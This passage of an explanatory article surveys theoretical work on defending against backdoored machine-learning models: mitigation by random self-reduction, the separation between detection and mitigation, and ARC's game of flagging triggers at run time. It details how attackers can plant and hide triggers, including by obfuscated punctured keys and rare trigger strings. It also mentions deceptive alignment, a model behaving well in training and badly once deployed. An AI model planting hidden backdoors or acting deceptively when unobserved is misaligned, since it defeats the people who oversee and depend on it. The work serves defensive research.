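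The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the delivered model must be accurate on average. The defender can test this with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trusted, labeled examples for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Second, the ground truth must have a suitable structure, such as being close to a polynomial. The defender usually has to assume this, although in some cases a few labeled examples are enough to test it. The assumption is more plausible than one about the model would be, because the attacker does not determine the ground truth. If it is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

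### Rebuilding a function from its strongest patterns

The global mitigator handles functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1, where all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Every such function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of the inputs in some set of positions. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold $\tau$ if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least $\tau$. Small decision trees have this property. For example, if a tree reaches its yes-or-no answer after at most three questions, every nonzero weight has absolute value at least 1/4.

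The defender first queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which efficiently finds the parities with large weights. With overwhelming probability, the list includes every parity whose weight in the model is at least $2\tau/3$ and none whose weight is below $\tau/2$. The defender then discards the model, estimates the weight of each listed parity from trusted, labeled examples, and adds the weighted parities to get a new model.

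The defender takes only the list from the model, and the attacker can't influence it because every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. Suppose that the delivered model and some Fourier-heavy function each match the ground truth with an average squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$. The weight of any parity then differs between the two by at most $\tau/3$. A parity with weight $\tau$ or more in the heavy function therefore has weight at least $2\tau/3$ in the model and is included in the list, while a parity with weight zero in the heavy function has weight at most $\tau/3$ in the model and is excluded.

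Querying the suspect model can save a great deal of computation. For functions whose parities each involve at most $\log_2 n$ positions, the standard way of learning from examples alone takes a number of steps that grows like $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no method using only examples can run in polynomial time. A defender who can query a suspect but accurate model needs only polynomial time.

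However, the model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no answers, it may be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. That is one input in 2,304 for the three-question tree, and about one in 590,000 for functions of 128 inputs whose parities involve up to seven positions. Eve's 90% accurate model would be wrong far too often. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable with this technique, because an attacker allowed a squared error of $\tau^2$ could delete one parity from the model, and the defender would never find it.

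### Linear functions and the choice of points on a line

The local mitigators handle tasks where the answer is a number and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region of $n$-dimensional space, such as a ball. In the simplest case, the ground truth is close to a linear function, possibly with a constant added.

Goldwasser and colleagues query two points that lie on a line with $x^*$, as in the quadratic example. The calculator trick would instead query a random point $u$ and the point $x^* - u$, and add the answers. The query at $u$ is safe, but $x^* - u$ depends on $x^*$, which the attacker may have picked, so it could fall in a corrupted area or outside the region. Any fixed steps along a line gave uniformly random points modulo 101, but they do not in ordinary space, so the defender has to choose the positions carefully.

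Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 centered at $x^*$. If the defender chooses each query by picking a random direction and then a uniformly random distance between 0 and 1, about half of the queries will fall within distance 1/2 of the center. That inner ball contains only $2^{-n}$ of the volume, which for $n=100$ is less than one part in $10^{30}$. An attacker could corrupt every answer in the inner ball with no measurable loss of accuracy, and would then control the answers to about half of the defender's queries.

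The correct procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues call correlated sampling, has two steps. The defender draws a first point $x$ uniformly from the whole region and extends the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the boundary. If this line has length $t$, the defender then places a second point $x'$ on it at a distance $r'$ from $x^*$, drawn with probability density

$$q(r')=\frac{n\,(r')^{n-1}}{t^n}.$$

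This density strongly favors the far end of the line, just as the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies mostly near its surface. Each point on its own is then uniform over the region, so a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs is wrong at either point with probability 1%. With $r$ as the distance from $x^*$ to $x$, the defender draws a straight line through the two answers and reads off its value at $x^*$:

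$$\frac{r\,M(x')-r'\,M(x)}{r-r'}.$$

Both points tend to be far from $x^*$ and close to each other. With $n=100$, their distances from $x^*$ are typically about 98.6% and 99.7% of the full length. Extending a line back to $x^*$ from two points 1% apart magnifies any small error in the answers about a hundredfold. In general, the error grows by a factor of order $n$. The defender therefore discards pairs that are too close together, repeats the procedure on many lines and takes the median.

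The theorem guarantees that if the model is within $\delta/(20n)$ of the correct answer on 99% of inputs, then for every input, the mitigator's answer is within $\delta$ of the canonical one with probability at least $1 - 4e^{-s}$. The mitigator uses $320s$ lines and no labeled examples beyond those for the accuracy check. With $s=7$, it makes at most 4,480 queries and fails less than 0.4% of the time, regardless of $n$. By contrast, fitting a linear function from scratch takes a number of labeled examples proportional to $n$.

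The required precision is harder to meet. Suppose a model predicts the tax someone owes from 1,000 numbers on a form. To guarantee an answer within \$1,000, the model would have to be within five cents on 99% of filings.

The attacker can also place the answer anywhere within the margin $\delta$, which matters if a decision depends on a cutoff. The defender can partly remedy this by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding it to a coarse grid. If the grid points are $100\delta$ apart, the attacker can change the rounded answer at most about 1% of the time, but the rounding can move the answer by up to $100\delta$.

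An improved version prevents the attacker from pushing answers in a chosen direction. It assumes the ground truth is a linear function plus random noise symmetric around zero. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the attacker can then bias the result only through errors that vary systematically with distance from $x^*$, and that these errors shift the estimates by a constant amount on average. The defender can measure this shift by comparing the model's answers with trusted labels, then subtract it. The corrected answer equals the canonical one on average for every input, although the attacker can still make it more variable.

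The defender combines the estimates by dividing them into batches, taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. Taking the median of the batch averages is more common, but it fails here because a single extreme value from the attacker can ruin a batch's average, and most batches may contain one.

With about $\sqrt n\,\ln n$ labeled examples, the error grows by a factor of $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$. This holds only when $n is large enough. Because of the constants in the proof, the theorem's bound on the chance of a larger error is below 100% only when the defender has more than about $2\times10^{17}$ labeled examples. A tighter proof might lower that number, but for now the lack of bias is the more useful part of the result.

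### Polynomials over ordinary numbers

If the ground truth is close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender draws $d+1$ points on each line by correlated sampling, fits a polynomial in one variable through the answers and evaluates it at $x^*$. As before, the defender repeats this and takes the median, and the number of queries does not depend on $n$.

Errors can grow by a factor of up to $4(80nd^2)^d$, much more than in the linear case. For a quadratic in 100 variables, this limit is about four billion. This problem did not arise modulo 101, because each answer was either exactly right or wrong, with no small errors to magnify.

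An example in the paper shows that even a better algorithm could not avoid all of this growth. Compare the function that is 0 everywhere on the unit ball with $1-\|x\|^2$, which is 1 at the center and falls to 0 at the surface. In 10,000 dimensions, the second function is below 0.01 on all but a fraction of about $e^{-50}$ of the ball. A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.01 almost everywhere under either ground truth, but under the second, the correct answer at the center is 1. The defender cannot determine which ground truth is correct by querying this model. For higher degrees, the unavoidable factor grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $d$.

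| Ground truth close to | Share of inputs the model may get wrong | Labeled examples beyond the accuracy check | Queries | Growth of small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy function, yes-or-no answers | $(\tau/12)^2$ | Grows with $1/\tau$, not with $n$ directly | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$ | Does not apply |
| Linear function | 1% | None | At most $640s$ | $20n$ |
| Linear function plus harmless noise | 10% | $s$ | $2s$ | $n^{0.9}$ for very large $n$ |
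| Polynomial of degree $d$ | $1/(20d)$ | None | $s(d+1)$ | $4(80nd^2)^d$ |

In the last three rows, a model gets an input wrong if it misses by more than the small tolerance that the theorem allows.

### Where the method cannot work

All four results assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose a procedure could clean any accurate model, whatever the distribution of inputs, using fewer resources than training from scratch. Applied to a model that is correct on every input, it would be a way to learn the task by choosing inputs and querying their labels instead of only studying random examples. But a 2009 theorem by Feldman shows that such queries give essentially no advantage when the distribution can be anything, because the learner can collect a large enough random sample, treat it as the entire distribution, and look up the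 answers to its queries there.

Real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed. A tax form filled in with random numbers would not resemble a real filing. Eve's model may be 90% accurate on real filings and worthless on random ones. The IRS's accuracy test would not reveal this because it uses real filings. To use the method on real data, a defender would need to generate queries that look like ordinary inputs and whose correct answers still combine into the answer for the target.

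Mitigation also requires the ground truth to have structure. In the extreme case, the correct answer for each input is an independent coin toss, so knowing one answer does not help predict any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case a mitigator using $k$ labeled examples and $q$ queries does no better than a learner with about $2(k+q)$ labeled examples and no model. Christiano and colleagues prove in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that, even with access to the weights, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Their proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and uses a somewhat different formal setting.

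The tasks with the strongest guarantees, such as linear prediction, are often simple enough for a defender to learn without help. People buy large neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to describe with a short formula, and the structural assumption is hardest to justify for those tasks. The method looks most promising when the ground truth has a known structure but labeled examples are scarce or learning from them takes too much computation.

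### Prospects for real models

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. They suggest looking for broader families of tasks with suitable structure, and using the model's weights, which none of their methods use. As of April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as open questions how well such methods work in practice, whether they can be combined with smoothing, and whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful way.

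For a chatbot, this would require turning a prompt into several others that each look like a random ordinary prompt, then computing the answer to the original from the replies. Paraphrasing does not achieve this, because every paraphrase has the same subject as the original. Factual questions look especially difficult, because the capital of one country cannot be worked out from the capitals of others. This kind of knowledge resembles the coin-toss case. Arithmetic and some formal reasoning have more structure, but they are a small part of what people ask chatbots to do.

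*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents software that automatically finds random self-reductions, including one for the sigmoid, a standard component of neural networks that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the sigmoid's output is read as a probability, adding two inputs multiplies the corresponding odds, so a user can recover the value at $x$ from the values at $x+r$ and $r$. This could protect against a faulty implementation of the sigmoid. It would not neutralize a backdoor in the learned weights, because nobody has a formula for what the whole network should compute, as they do for the sigmoid.

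The approach would be most valuable to defenders who cannot obtain representative examples of triggers, and Kaneko calls it the natural response in that case. Defenders who have the model's weights can sometimes obtain such examples. In one of Kaneko's experiments, a defender who knew the attacker's chosen output used an existing search method to find likely triggers, then labeled each by whether it activated the backdoor. The labeled examples were enough to reconstruct trigger rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but reconstruction mostly failed when the rules required ten.

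## When an answer can be corrected but the attack cannot be flagged

A defender who has recomputed an answer from random queries can also query the model directly and compare the two answers. If the task allows only one correct answer and the recomputed one is reliable, any difference means the model made a mistake. On such tasks, a defender who can correct answers can apparently also flag bad inputs.

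In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that this holds for classification but, under cryptographic assumptions, fails for at least one generative task, where an input can have many valid answers. So far theirs is the only line of work that formally separates the two abilities. Their attackers craft inputs against an honestly trained model instead of planting a backdoor in it, so only part of the result applies here.

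### A game in three moves

The defender trains a model $f$ and gives the attacker a full copy, but may keep private notes from training. The attacker studies $f$ and sends back an input or a batch of inputs. The defender then responds, using far less data than it used for training.

In what Gluch and Goldwasser call defense by detection, the defender must either keep $f$'s answer or flag the input. In defense by mitigation, the defender may compute a new answer and may also flag the input. In both, $f$ must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender must rarely flag them. Whatever an efficient attacker sends, the defender must either answer correctly or flag the input, except with small probability.

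For classification, a defender who has either detection or mitigation can build the other. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender only has to return $f$'s answer together with the flag. This counts as mitigation only because the definition of mitigation allows flags, and the defender still lacks the right answer to a flagged input.

In the other direction, the defender compares $f$'s answers with the corrected ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate the defender tolerates. On a batch of ordinary inputs, $f$ and the corrected answers are each wrong at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time, with high probability, so they differ on at most $4\varepsilon$ of the batch. The defender flags any batch where they differ on more than that. If an attacker made $f$ wrong on more than $7\varepsilon$ of a batch without causing a flag, the corrected answers would be wrong on more than $3\varepsilon$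 of it, which a working mitigation rules out. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and 1,000 inputs, the defender flags a batch with more than 40 differences, and $f$ almost certainly makes no more than 70 errors on an unflagged batch.

### Why many valid answers break the comparison

Two good models will summarize the same document differently, and both summaries may be fine, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly every input.

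The defender could instead check whether $f$'s answer is valid, which is often easier than producing one. To prove a separation, Gluch and Goldwasser needed a task where this check fails too, so they built one in which half of the inputs are encrypted.

The task uses digital signatures, which nobody can forge without a secret key. Each unencrypted training example contains a new signature. An input of level $k$ contains a proof that someone holds $k$ different signatures, and a valid answer is a proof for at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$ signatures. The proofs reveal nothing about the signatures behind them, so having a proof for 100 signatures does not help anyone make one for 110. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer inputs up to a level proportional to $K$. Ordinary inputs almost never exceed that level, because level $k$ occurs with probability $2^{-k}$.

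However, a valid answer to one input is also a valid, harder input. The attacker starts at level 1 and keeps feeding $f$ its own answers until $f$ fails. If $f$ can answer up to about level 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input that $f$ failed to answer and submits it.

The encryption is fully homomorphic, so a model can compute an encrypted answer from an encrypted input without decrypting either. The attacker's input looks to the defender like any other encrypted input, and no efficient test can determine its level. The defender can't check $f$'s answer either, because it is also encrypted.

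The attacker must also confirm that $f$ fails on encrypted inputs, where the defender could have hidden extra ability. To make this possible, every encrypted example comes with a key that decrypts messages encrypted for a different, randomly chosen identity. The attacker collects these keys, encrypts test inputs for the matching identities, runs $f$ on the encrypted inputs and decrypts the results.

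The defender can still answer correctly. In the most recent version of the proof, a defender who trains on $K = 10{,}000$ examples keeps 2,500 signatures private. When an input arrives, the defender draws 400 fresh examples, takes 50 more signatures from them and makes one proof for all 2,550. An attacker limited to 2,500 examples cannot make a valid input above level 2,500, and an input at that level needs an answer for exactly 2,550 signatures. The defender can therefore answer every input the attacker can make without learning the level of the encrypted ones, but this defense never flags an input.

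Correcting the answer depends on the attacker having studied a slightly weaker model than the one the defender uses to answer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the theorem would still hold if the defender collected the extra examples during training and hid them. Extra examples do not help a defender who can only flag inputs, because they do not reveal the level of an encrypted input.

### Answering after the input arrives

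In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper with a third author, Struss, and recast the comparison. An adversarial defense now fixes its model and its flagging rule before the attacker moves, while an active adversarial defense may compute a new answer after seeing the input. Both use the same kind of flagging rule, so they differ only in how they answer. A defense succeeds against a given attacker if its answers are mostly correct or if it flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

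Theorem 7 of the revision measures each side's resources by the size of the circuit it uses, roughly the number of elementary operations. It concerns a specially built generative task and has two parts:

- A defender who spends $S$ on training and about $\sqrt S$ after seeing the input answers almost every attack correctly, even if the attacker spends $S$ or any fixed multiple of it.
- Every defender who spends $S$ and publishes a fixed model loses to some attacker who spends about $\sqrt S$ times the cost of running that model once. The model answers at least about a quarter of this attacker's inputs wrongly, and the defender flags them no more or less often than ordinary inputs.

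The exact exponent is $1/(2\eta)$ instead of one half, where $\eta$ lies between one half and 1 and measures how well the underlying problem resists being sped up by parallel computing. If $S$ is $10^{12}$ and $\eta$ is 0.9, the defender's extra work is about 5 million operations instead of 1 million, ignoring factors that depend on the input's length. The theorem also requires that the published model take no more than roughly $\sqrt S$ operations to run.

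The task is a long computation that has to run step by step. An input contains a certified record of the computation's state after $\ell$ steps, and a valid answer is a certified state at least about $\sqrt\ell$ steps later. A published model can store only a limited number of these states, and the attacker jumps from one to the next until the model has no valid answer. The active defender continues from the state in the input for another $\sqrt\ell$ steps, without using the trained model or any notes from training.

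The revision also keeps the version based on numbers of examples:

| | Resource: training examples | Resource: computation |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's training | $K$ | $S$ |
| Defender's extra work after seeing the input | About $\sqrt K$ | About $\sqrt S$ |
| Attackers that the active defender withstands | Up to $K/4$ | Up to any fixed multiple of $S$ |
| Cost of defeating any fixed model | About $\sqrt K$ | About $\sqrt S$ runs of the model |
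| Tools assumed to exist | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, strongly unforgeable signatures, zk-SNARKs | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, incrementally verifiable computation, non-parallelizing problems |

In April 2025, Gluch and Goldwasser had already assumed the three tools in the middle column. Identity-based encryption lets anyone encrypt a message for a named recipient. Strongly unforgeable signatures prevent an outsider from making a new signature, even for a message that has already been signed. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that someone knows certain data, without revealing the data. Incrementally verifiable computation attaches a proof to a running calculation and updates it at each step. A non-parallelizing problem takes a long sequence of steps to solve, and extra processors cannot shorten it much. The revision also requires a technical condition on the encryption,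 so that computing on valid encrypted inputs gives the right result. Together these assumptions are much stronger than the existence of one-way functions, which is all the black-box backdoor theorem needs.

The revision builds on *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which proved that every classification task has at least one of the following: an adversarial defense, a watermark or a transferable attack. A watermark is a backdoor that owners plant in their own model so that they can later prove it is theirs. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of resources. The revision removes the watermark from this list for yes-or-no tasks that a defender can learn with few enough resources. Each of these tasks has either a fixed defense or a transferable attack, provided that one side can use about the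 square of the other's resources. The generative task in Theorem 7 has neither when the two sides have comparable resources, because fixed models fail on it but an active defender succeeds.

A transferable attack can defeat both flagging and correction. In one example, each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct answer is the encrypted one. The two bits match in ordinary inputs, so a model that copies the visible bit is always right on them. An attacker chooses the two bits independently, so they differ half the time. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can detect this or answer correctly much more than half the time. So although detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, a defender may be able to do neither.

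### What applies to backdoors

Gluch and Goldwasser point out that if the trainer may be malicious, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent, even for classification.

The comparison test seems to carry over when a local mitigator is available, because a mitigator's guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate model, including one supplied by an attacker. For the quadratic modulo 101, a defender who recomputes an answer with 303 queries and compares it with the model's direct answer will notice an error at that input more than 99.6% of the time. But the test also catches ordinary errors. If the model is wrong on one input in nine, the test will flag about 11% of ordinary inputs, so a flag shows that the model made a mistake but not that anyone planted it. A long record of flags could be more informative, for instance if the errors kept favoring the same taxpayers.

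This test is of little use for a chatbot, because neutralizing its backdoors would usually change the wording of its answers even to harmless prompts. Checking prompts before they reach the model also has limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones for some language models.

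The positive half of the separation is harder to apply to backdoors. In both constructed tasks, the published model fails because it is too weak for the attacker's input, and a little more data or computation corrects the failure. A backdoored model may be capable enough and still misbehave when it receives the trigger. Extra computation will not fix that if the defender uses it to run the same model.

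The version based on examples also assumes that the defender has private notes from training and that the attacker has at most a quarter as many examples. A state that receives a rival's model has no such notes, and the rival probably has more data. The version based on computation avoids both problems. Its defender never consults the published model, so no backdoor in that model could affect the answers. The defender can do without the model only because each input already contains nearly all the work needed to answer it. A state that wants to use a rival's model presumably cannot produce the answers itself with so little computation.

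Gluch and Goldwasser see a parallel between their work and AI companies' growing use of run-time computation to make models more robust. Their theorems show that, on tasks designed for the proof, such computation can achieve something no fixed model can. The theorems do not show how much it helps on the tasks people give to language models.

The theory of backdoors themselves uses a different game. In the version Christiano and colleagues studied in 2024, the attacker does plant the backdoor and chooses the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker therefore cannot craft a particularly deceptive input, whereas the attackers described here can. Głuch and colleagues conclude that these differences make defense easier in one respect and harder in another, so neither set of results directly implies the other.

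## Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, developed a formal theory of run-time flagging in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (published at the theory conference ITCS in 2025). The 2022 theorems had ruled out model inspection in some cases, so the researchers also gave the defender the input that might carry the trigger.

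### The game

The game concerns functions that give a yes-or-no answer, written as 1 or 0, to an input of $n$ bits. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the paper, this restriction makes little difference, because a defender can read a longer answer one bit at a time. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and a clean function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$, such as all networks with a given architecture.
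2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ at $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$. The defender must accept or reject.

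The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw unlimited random inputs labeled by that function, but it never sees ground-truth labels. It wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

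In the tax example, Eve builds an honest model. A randomly chosen taxpayer then bribes her, and she alters the model to pass that person's filing while changing almost no other answers. When a filing arrives, the IRS must decide whether it is the one Eve was paid to pass.

### Why chance draws the trigger

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows that the order of the moves matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and that all inputs are equally likely. With 20-bit inputs, there are 1,048,576 inputs and the same number of functions.

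If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger, it could pick the function whose single 1 is at $x^*$. For $f^*$ it could then pick the function whose single 1 is at some other random input, in effect removing the special case at $x^*$. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in about a million. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function whose 1 is at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

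Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to $f$ first. The trigger is then almost certainly an input on which $f$ outputs 0. The attacker needs a function that outputs 1 on the trigger, and the class contains only one. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function it receives outputs 1 on the accompanying input, and will lose about one game in a million.

An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would have an even easier task. ARC explains that the attacker could look for two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input where they disagree as the trigger.

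### How flexible the class is

The defender's chances depend on how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. A class shatters a set of $m$ inputs if it contains a function for each of the $2^m$ ways to label them with 0 or 1. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension as the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

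Rules that audit everyone whose income is above some cutoff have VC dimension 1. The cutoff can be set to audit or pass any one person, but no cutoff audits the poorer of two people and passes the richer. Rules that audit everyone between two cutoffs have VC dimension 2. The class in the 20-bit example has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two inputs.

VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random inputs labeled by an unknown function from the class. Whatever the function and the input distribution, the learner must, with high probability, produce a rule that errs on at most a chosen share of new inputs. This takes roughly the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error rate in examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

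### Learning the function again and taking a vote

Let $d$ be the VC dimension and suppose the defender has unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest win probability $p$ it can guarantee satisfies

$$1-15d\varepsilon\;\le\;p\;\le\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon,$$

except that $p$ never falls below one half and a bound below one half says nothing more. Defense therefore succeeds when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

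The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class shatters, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker chooses the clean answers to the $d-1$ inputs by tossing coins, and if the trigger is one of those inputs, flips the answer there. The answers are equally random with or without the flip, so the defender can only guess. With $d=1{,}001$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, the trigger is always one of the $d-1$ inputs, because their probabilities add up to one.

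The lower limit comes from a defense that learns the function again from its own answers:

1. Draw slightly more than $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use a learning method on this sample to predict the answer to the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer the function actually gives.

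A larger sample makes each prediction more accurate but is more likely to include inputs whose answers the attacker changed. When the sample size is $1/(5\varepsilon)$, at least four samples in five contain no changed answers, so a learner given one of these cannot tell that the attacker altered the function and predicts what the clean function would have answered.

Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a method in 1994 that predicts a new answer from an unaltered sample with an error rate of at most the VC dimension divided by the sample size, which is 0.5% here. A majority of the votes can therefore be wrong on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, since otherwise the average error rate would exceed 0.5%.

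For triggers the bound is 2%, because the defender has to allow for contaminated samples. With 1,400 votes, the chance that contamination spoils at least a quarter of them is below 0.1%. Averaging the two cases gives a win probability of about 98.5%. The upper limit is 99.95%, so another method might do better, but none can be perfect.

Those 1,400 votes require 280 million inputs. The suspect function labels them, so the defender doesn't need to know any correct answers but does need inputs from the right distribution.

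The win probability also assumes that half of all inputs are triggers. If only ten filings in a million contained a trigger, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false flags. That could be acceptable for the IRS, which has human auditors, but would be hard to tolerate in an automated system.

A trigger chosen by the attacker is a more serious problem than a random one. The relearned functions are accurate on average over the distribution, which helps against a random trigger. But Eve could choose a type of filing so rare that it appears in none of the samples. The learner would then have little basis for a prediction, and the vote could easily produce the output she wants.

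ARC designed the game with a related problem in mind, deceptive alignment. Its researchers worry that, without any outside attacker, a model could behave well during training and badly once it finds signs that training has ended. ARC acknowledges that the trigger would then depend on the model's own reasoning instead of chance. Learning a new model might also reproduce the behavior, since learning produced it originally.

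### A class with a trillion parameters

ARC describes the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters. If a network with a trillion parameters has a VC dimension of $10^{12}$, the same 98.5% guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $10^{-15}$, or one answer in a quadrillion. The upper limit implies that no defense could guarantee 98.5% if $\varepsilon$ were above about $3\times10^{-14}$.

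The true VC dimension may be larger. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that for $L$ layers, $W$ parameters and inputs of $T$ tokens, the VC dimension can grow like

$$LW\log(TW/L).$$

With 100 layers, a trillion parameters and a million tokens, this is about $5\times10^{15}$, ignoring constants. The proof replaces the usual softmax attention, which spreads weight over many tokens, with a version that considers only the highest-scoring ones.

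*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of transformers with softmax attention grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length. However, the constant in the bound depends on the particular network, so the result doesn't provide a numerical limit for a trillion-parameter model.

Both results allow parameters of unlimited precision, but actual weights have a fixed number of bits, which gives a simpler limit. A class of $N$ functions can shatter at most $\log_2 N$ inputs, and a trillion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$ functions. The VC dimension is therefore at most $1.6\times10^{13}$ for any architecture, and an $\varepsilon$ of about $6\times10^{-17}$ is small enough for the 98.5% guarantee.

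An attacker could easily stay below that rate, for example by using a string of 20 random letters as the trigger, which practically no ordinary prompt will contain. But even with a VC dimension of $10^{12}$, the defender needs 200 trillion inputs for each sample. At ten billion prompts a day, collecting one sample would take about 55 years, and the defender would then have to train a model on it and repeat the process for every vote.

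These figures describe the worst case. Neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and ARC notes that the defense would benefit too. But the defender would then be relying on experience with ordinary networks, and the guarantee would no longer hold against an attacker who can choose the function from the class.

Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that avoids relearning. The defender draws a random function $h$ from the class, strongly favoring functions that agree with the received function $f'$ on most inputs. It rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the suspect input. The probability of drawing $h$ is proportional to

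$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $P$ is a distribution the defender fixes in advance, $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and $m$ controls how close $h$ has to be. An attacker who changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers can change the probability of drawing any particular function by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$.

The general guarantee is slightly weaker than for learning and voting, but the defender can check how well the method works on the received function. Suppose $m\varepsilon=0.1$ and the drawn functions disagree with the received one on 1% of ordinary inputs. The defense then fails at most about 1.5% of the time, whatever the VC dimension. The trigger must still be random, and nobody can draw exactly from this distribution for a large network. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding random noise to the received network's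 weights, but the proof would no longer apply.

### When computing time is limited

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. For some classes the defender can replace it with an efficient PAC learner, and Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. To win with 99% probability, for example, the defender sets both the learner's error rate and its chance of failure to 1 in 1,200 and takes 922 votes.

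Some classes are defendable even though nobody can learn them efficiently. One example is a class of $2^n$ functions whose output on each input was set by an independent coin toss. A learner can't predict outputs it hasn't seen. But any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function that differs from the clean one on only a tiny share of inputs, and the defender wins by always accepting.

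The proof uses the random oracle model, in which every program can read the same enormous table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a version without the oracle holds if one-way functions exist.

This example is somewhat unsatisfying because the attacker cannot plant a backdoor at all. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class by letting each function list one exceptional input and its answer. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether the suspect input is the exception. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, they give a more natural defense that examines how the tree reached its answer.

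For general circuits, however, they prove that no efficient defense exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that any two with the same size and behavior look alike afterward. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct it from well-studied assumptions.

The attack starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce answers that look random to anyone without the key. The attacker scrambles a program containing the key and uses it as the clean function $f$. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the same answers on every input except $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored function is a scrambled program containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for $x^*$.

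A third program, with the punctured key and the correct answer for $x^*$, shows why the defender can't tell them apart. It behaves exactly like $f$, so scrambling hides the difference between those two. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is correct. An efficient defender can therefore distinguish $f$ from the backdoored program with at most a negligible advantage over guessing.

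A defender with unlimited time would not have this difficulty, because the attacker changed only one of $2^n$ answers. With 100-bit inputs, the learn-and-vote defense would fail with a probability of only about $10^{-17}$, even if describing a function took a trillion bits. A defender with the original key could also flag the trigger, by using the key to compute the correct answer at $x^*$. Records of how a developer built a model can therefore make flagging feasible when the finished model alone does not.

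The clean function in this proof is itself a scrambled program. A verifying state could refuse any model that contained such a program, but it would need a way to tell deliberate scrambling from the ordinary difficulty of understanding a trained network.

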